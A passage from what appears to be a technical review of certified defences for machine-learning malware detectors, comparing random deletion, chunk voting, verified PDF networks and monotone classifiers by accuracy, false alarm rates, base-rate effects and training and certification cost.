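| Random deletion, 97% | VTFeed | 98.9% | 92.1% | 0.5% for both |
| Random deletion, 99% | VTFeed | 98.9% | 86.9% | 0.5% for both |
| DRSM-4 | PACE | 98.61% | 98.18% | Not reported |
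| DRSM-24 | PACE | 98.61% | 90.24% | Not reported |
| Chunk voting, MalConv, 512 bytes | BODMAS | 96.96% | 96.06% | Not reported |
| Chunk voting, MalConvGCT, 2,048 bytes | BODMAS | 96.71% | 96.29% | Not reported |
| Chunk voting, AvastConv, 1,024 bytes | BODMAS | 98.69% | 96.05% | Not reported |
| PDF network, delete 1 and insert 1 | Contagio | 99.95% | 99.74% | 0.07% → 0.56% |
| PDF network, all three properties | Contagio | 99.95% | 99.15% | 0.07% → 1.89% |
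| Non-negative MalConv | PACE | 98.61% | 88.36% | Not reported |
| Monotone network, 40 features | Gimenez and colleagues' test set | 89.9% (AUC) | 69.0% (AUC) | Not reported |
| Monotone boosted trees, 40 features | Gimenez and colleagues' test set | 92.3% (AUC) | 76.2% (AUC) | Not reported |

Saha and colleagues highlight a clean accuracy of 98.18 percent and a certified accuracy of up to 53.97 percent, but these figures come from different models. DRSM-4, which has the higher clean accuracy, certifies only 12.2 percent of files. Clean accuracy falls to 97.79 percent with eight windows, 95.88 with 12 and 93.3 with 16, because each window is smaller and less likely to contain enough evidence that the file is malicious. Saha and colleagues suggest that an additional trained layer could recover some of the lost accuracy. If that layer replaced the vote, the guarantee would need a new proof,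 because the current one relies on counting votes.

The non-negative MalConv in the table loses ten points, and it gains no valid guarantee because only its last layer is constrained. A properly constrained version might lose less. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* leaves non-negative MalConv out of its comparison because Gibert and colleagues could not reproduce the original results.

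### Missed malware or false alarms

Every detector has a threshold that trades missed malware against false alarms, so a certificate's effect on each kind of error depends on where researchers set the threshold. Huang and colleagues adjusted each model until its false positive rate was 0.5 percent, so nearly all the lost accuracy comes from missed malware. On Sleipnir2, undefended MalConv misses 1.8 percent of malware. The version with 99.5 percent deletion misses 6.8 percent, almost four times as much, though its accuracy is 2.4 points lower. Lowering the share of votes needed for a malicious verdict gives malware a larger certified radius and hardly changes the miss rate, which stays between 6.6 and 7.1 percent.

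The guarantees make the PDF networks less accurate, almost entirely by adding false alarms. Chen and colleagues tested the networks on 2,698 benign and 3,448 malicious files from Contagio, a public collection, and reported percentages precise enough to calculate the number of errors.

| Model | False alarms | False positive rate | Missed malware | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 | 0.07% | 1 | Under 1 min |
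| Ensemble | 7 | 0.26% | 1 | 2 min |
| Verified training, delete 1 | 9 | 0.33% | 1 | 11 min |
| Verified training, insert 1 | 16 | 0.59% | 1 | 102 min |
| Verified training, delete 1 and insert 1 | 15 | 0.56% | 1 | 84 min |
| Verified training, insert 42 | 52 | 1.93% | 1 | 6 min |
| Verified training, all three properties | 51 | 1.89% | 1 | 84 min |
| Monotone classifier, 100 trees | 48 | 1.78% | 11 | 1 min |

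Verified training did not make any of these networks miss more malware. Training a network to resist insertions causes more false alarms than training it to resist deletions, probably because malware with added content can look like an ordinary document. The exact ratios are uncertain because the counts are small. The ordinary network raised two false alarms, and another sample of the same size could easily have produced none or four.

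Defences without proofs can reduce accuracy even more. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training raised the false positive rate to as much as 85 percent for PDFs and 67 percent for Android apps. For programs, Saha and colleagues cite a study in which training against one attack reduced the detection rate to between 84.4 and 90.1 percent.

Neither paper on chunk voting gives a false positive rate. About half of DRSM's test files are benign, so with an error rate of 1.82 percent, DRSM-4's false positive rate could be as high as about 3.6 percent. DRSM-24's could be as high as about 19.5 percent.

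The results of Gibert and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the share of benign files their system passes. They report an AUC for each detector that is always within 0.2 points of its accuracy, which suggests that they computed the AUC from the final verdicts instead of the scores. If so, the AUC is the average of the share of malware caught and the share of benign files passed. They also report the share caught among 500 malicious test files, so the share of benign files passed is twice the AUC minus that share.

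| Base model | Malware caught, undefended | Malware caught, chunk voting | Estimated false positive rate, undefended | Estimated false positive rate, chunk voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, 512 bytes | 94.2% | 96.8% | 0.4% | 4.7% |
| MalConvGCT, 2,048 bytes | 95.0% | 97.0% | 1.7% | 4.4% |
| AvastConv, 1,024 bytes | 97.8% | 94.2% | 0.4% | 2.1% |

Chunk voting with MalConv loses less than one percentage point of accuracy, but it may raise around ten times as many false alarms. Each false-alarm rate was estimated from only 500 files, so it could be off by about two percentage points, or by more if those files are not typical of the test set. But the estimated rate rises for all three models, probably because shared library code inside malware is labelled as malicious during training.

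### A million harmless files a day

Accuracy hides such an increase in false positives because most test sets are about half malware, whereas most files on real computers are harmless. Chen and colleagues refer to the base-rate fallacy, the mistake of judging a test without considering how rare its target is. Suppose a company uses a detector that catches 95 percent of malware to scan a million benign files and 1,000 malicious ones a day.

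| False positive rate | Accuracy on a balanced test set | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.45% | 1,000 | 49% |
| 0.5% | 97.25% | 5,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 97.00% | 10,000 | 9% |

Accuracy falls by less than half a percentage point from the first row to the last, while the number of false alarms grows tenfold. At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, an analyst would have to check about 11 alarms to find one malicious file.

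If the company scanned PDFs, the ordinary network would raise about 700 false alarms a day at its measured rate. The network trained on deletion and insertion in one subtree would raise 5,600, and the one trained on all three properties 18,900. In practice, a list of known harmless files would remove many of these alarms because the same files recur, but it would not help with new software.

The rate of missed malware is easier to interpret because it applies directly to the 1,000 malicious files. If those files resembled the ones in Sleipnir2, random deletion at 99.5 percent would miss 68 of them a day instead of 18.

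A detector that uses random deletion can also abstain. At 99.5 percent deletion, it abstains on 0.2 percent of Sleipnir2 files. On VTFeed, it abstains on 0.9 percent of files at 97 percent deletion and 0.8 percent at 99 percent. If it abstains equally often on benign and malicious files, treating abstentions as suspicious would add about 2,000 alarms a day at the Sleipnir2 rate and 8,000 or 9,000 at the VTFeed rates. Both VTFeed figures are larger than the 5,000 ordinary false alarms.

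### Easy and hard test sets

Undefended MalConv has an accuracy of 98.9 percent on both Sleipnir2 and VTFeed, so the two datasets look equally difficult. Random deletion shows that they are not. At 97 percent deletion, accuracy falls by 1.5 points on Sleipnir2 and by 6.8 on VTFeed. At 99 percent, it falls by 0.8 points on Sleipnir2 and by 12 on VTFeed. (The text of *RS-Del* puts the loss on VTFeed at no more than 7 percent, which matches its results only for 97 percent deletion.)

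Because the false positive rate is fixed at 0.5 percent, accuracy also indicates roughly how much malware the detector misses. On VTFeed, undefended MalConv misses about one malicious file in 60. With random deletion, it misses about one in seven at a 97 percent deletion rate and one in four at 99 percent.

Huang and colleagues attribute the high accuracy on fragments partly to simple signals, such as file size, that survive deletion. This explanation fits Sleipnir2 better than VTFeed, because all of Sleipnir2's benign files come from one virtual machine and may share superficial traits that remain visible in a fragment. People around the world submitted VTFeed's benign files to VirusTotal, so those files probably have fewer traits in common.

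A company's own files could be even harder to classify, because a real detector also has to handle the disputed files that VTFeed leaves out. VTFeed includes a file as malicious only if at least 40 of 68 antivirus products flagged it, and as benign only if none did.

*RS-Del* reports its main result, a certified accuracy of 91 percent at 128 bytes, on the Sleipnir2 dataset. On VTFeed, the detector already misses about a quarter of malware at a 99 percent deletion rate. A 128-byte guarantee there would need a higher deletion rate, which would probably make the detector miss even more malware.

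The reduction in score from chunk voting can also vary within one dataset. In tests by Gibert and colleagues on BODMAS, the undefended AvastConv classifier scores above 98 percent on both the validation set and the newer programs in the test set. Adding chunk voting lowers its score to about 87 percent on the validation set, a drop of more than 11 points, and to 95 to 96 percent on the test set, a drop of between two and four points.

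Gibert and colleagues do not explain this gap. The validation set may contain a type of program that is hard to recognise from single chunks. The gap also seems to depend partly on the base classifier, since it is only one to two points with MalConv. A different mix of benign and malicious files cannot explain the gap if the reported AUC is the average of the two success rates, because that average does not depend on the mix and falls just as far.

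In their clean accuracy tests, Huang and colleagues chose the threshold that gave a 0.5 percent false positive rate on the test set itself, using its labels. That rate is therefore not a forecast either, because a defender has to choose the threshold on old files and apply it to new ones. Their attack experiments were more realistic, because they chose the threshold on the validation set. The clean accuracy comparison between defended and undefended models is still fairly sound, because both had the same advantage.

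Saha and colleagues trained a MalConv model on EMBER and VTFeed programs. It was 98.91 percent accurate on VTFeed test files, but it misclassified 12.22 percent of the benign programs in PACE, which they had collected in 2022, two years after VTFeed. This model had no certified defence, so new software can add far more false alarms than the certificates do.

### What monotone classifiers give up

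A monotone classifier cannot use signs that a file is harmless, and its features must be ones that the attacker cannot lower. The results of Gimenez and colleagues let us separate the effects of these two restrictions. With the full EMBER feature set, ordinary boosted trees have an AUC of 97.5 percent. Restricting them to the 40 hand-picked features lowers it to 92.3 percent, and then making them monotone lowers it to 76.2 percent, a drop about three times as large.

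Monotonicity reduces the neural network's performance even more. On the hand-picked features, the monotone network ranks nearly one in three pairs of files in the wrong order, compared with one in ten for the ordinary network. On EMBER features, the monotone network scores only 4.2 points lower than the ordinary one, but it has no guarantee because an attacker can decrease many of the feature values.

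Gimenez and colleagues consider an ordinary random forest on the hand-picked features the best compromise. It has an AUC of 94.6 percent, and their attacks evaded it on only 1.5 percent of files. Choosing the certified boosted trees instead would lower the AUC by 18 points to rule out attacks that mostly failed against the forest in the tests. Stronger attacks might do better against the forest, since its robustness isn't proven.

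A better choice of features could reduce the loss. Gimenez and colleagues removed only the EMBER features whose values had decreased in at least one of their 1,033 example attacks. With the remaining features, monotone boosted trees reached 86.7 percent, ten points more than with the hand-picked features, but without a certificate.

These figures do not measure how much malware a monotone detector would catch at an acceptable false positive rate. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag half of all benign files. The test set has 55,000 malicious files but only 4,611 benign ones, so a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would mean about five files. The test was also harder than usual because none of its 550 malware families appeared in the training data.

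The monotone detector of Incer and colleagues gives a more practical figure, detecting 62 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent. Chen and colleagues report that monotonicity lowered the detection rate by 13 percent. Their own monotone PDF classifiers caught about 99 percent of malware, but on a much smaller dataset. Incer and colleagues used more than 1.1 million programs and tested on files newer than the training data, which suggests that the PDF results understate how much monotonicity reduces accuracy. Running a monotone model beside an ordinary one, as Microsoft does, avoids much of the loss in detection, but each model adds its own false alarms.

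Global properties other than monotonicity seem to reduce accuracy less, at least for spam. In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, the Twitter classifier with all five properties had a true positive rate 5.4 percent lower than ordinary boosted trees and a false positive rate 0.1 percent higher. Nobody has measured the same effect for programs or PDFs. Among the certified tree ensembles, the large-spread forest of 101 trees lost about ten points of clean accuracy on the malware dataset REWEMA.

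### Time to train, scan and certify

The time to classify a file matters most because the detector has to classify every file. The time to certify one matters less because a defender can monitor the detector by certifying a sample of files overnight.

| Method | Work for a verdict | Extra work for a certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Random deletion | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
| Chunk voting, 512-byte chunks | One query per chunk, about 2,000 for a one-megabyte file | None |
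| DRSM | 4 to 24 queries | None |
| Verified PDF network | One query | 42 bound calculations for insertion in one subtree, about five for deletion |
| Tree ensemble with bounded feature changes | One query | A search over the leaves that the attacker can reach |
| Monotone classifier or other global property | One query | None per file |

Huang and colleagues needed 65 hours of machine time to certify the Sleipnir2 test set at 95 percent deletion, or about 17 seconds per file. Undefended MalConv classified the same files in five minutes. Certification took 140 hours for the version that deletes whole instructions, and 210 hours for masking. Certifying VTFeed, which has twice as many test files and probably larger ones, took 500 hours, while the undefended model classified them in four minutes.

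At 17 seconds per file, certifying a million files a day would take about 195 machines. Giving only verdicts would take about 40, because the detector would need 1,000 copies of each file instead of 5,000. But the detector uses the second sample to decide whether to abstain, so a product that abstains has to process all 5,000 copies on every scan.

Most of this time may be avoidable. For a one-megabyte file at 99 percent deletion, making 1,000 copies took 8.8 seconds on the processor, while classifying them took 0.04 seconds on the graphics card. Huang and colleagues note that they had not optimised the deletion step, which could run in parallel or on the graphics card. A program could also randomly draw the lengths of the gaps between surviving bytes instead of deciding whether to delete each byte, which would reduce the random numbers needed per copy from a million to about 10,000.

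Using fewer copies would also save time. Gibert and colleagues found that 20 copies gave nearly the same accuracy as 100, but they appear to have deleted only 3 percent of the bytes, which makes the copies almost identical. At 99.5 percent deletion, two copies of a file share hardly any bytes, and a small sample is more likely to give the wrong majority when the vote is close.

Chunk voting is much faster than random deletion. It may need more queries for a large file, but the chunks add up to only about the length of the file, while 1,000 copies at 99.5 percent deletion add up to about five times that length. In tests by Gibert and colleagues on files of up to one megabyte, chunk voting raised MalConv's average time per file on an ordinary processor from 0.013 to 0.054 seconds. At that speed, one machine could scan a million files in about 15 hours. AvastConv's time rose from 0.054 to 0.67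 seconds, so scanning a million files in a day would require eight machines. On a graphics card, AvastConv's time less than doubled.

Once a chunk-voting detector has counted the votes, computing the certificate takes only a subtraction. A product could therefore report a certificate with every verdict and, for example, send files with a narrow majority to a sandbox.

Verified PDF networks and monotone classifiers have the same structure as ordinary models, so they scan at about the same speed. The PDF networks take more work to train, and how much more depends mainly on how many sets of edits the verifier has to bound. Chen and colleagues trained theirs on a desktop computer. Insertion in one subtree gives 42 sets for each malicious training file, or 288,414 in total, and training took 102 minutes. Insertion in all 42 subtrees gives one set per file, and training took six minutes.

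Training with random deletion took 39 hours on Sleipnir2, compared with 22 for the undefended model, because it made twice as many passes through the data, though each pass was slightly faster. Masking took about five times as long per pass as deletion because the masked copies keep their full length. Chunk voting takes little compute to train because the base classifier processes only one chunk of each file per pass.

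Malware changes, so a defender has to retrain any of these detectors regularly. Each new model needs new proofs, and only the monotone classifiers and chunk voting provide them without further computation. For the PDF networks, recertifying the test set against insertion in one subtree means bounding 143,472 sets. With random deletion, measuring the certified accuracy of each new version would take another 65 or 500 hours, unless the defender estimated it from a smaller sample. Certifying 1,000 files at 17 seconds each takes less than five hours and gives the certified accuracy to within about three percentage points.
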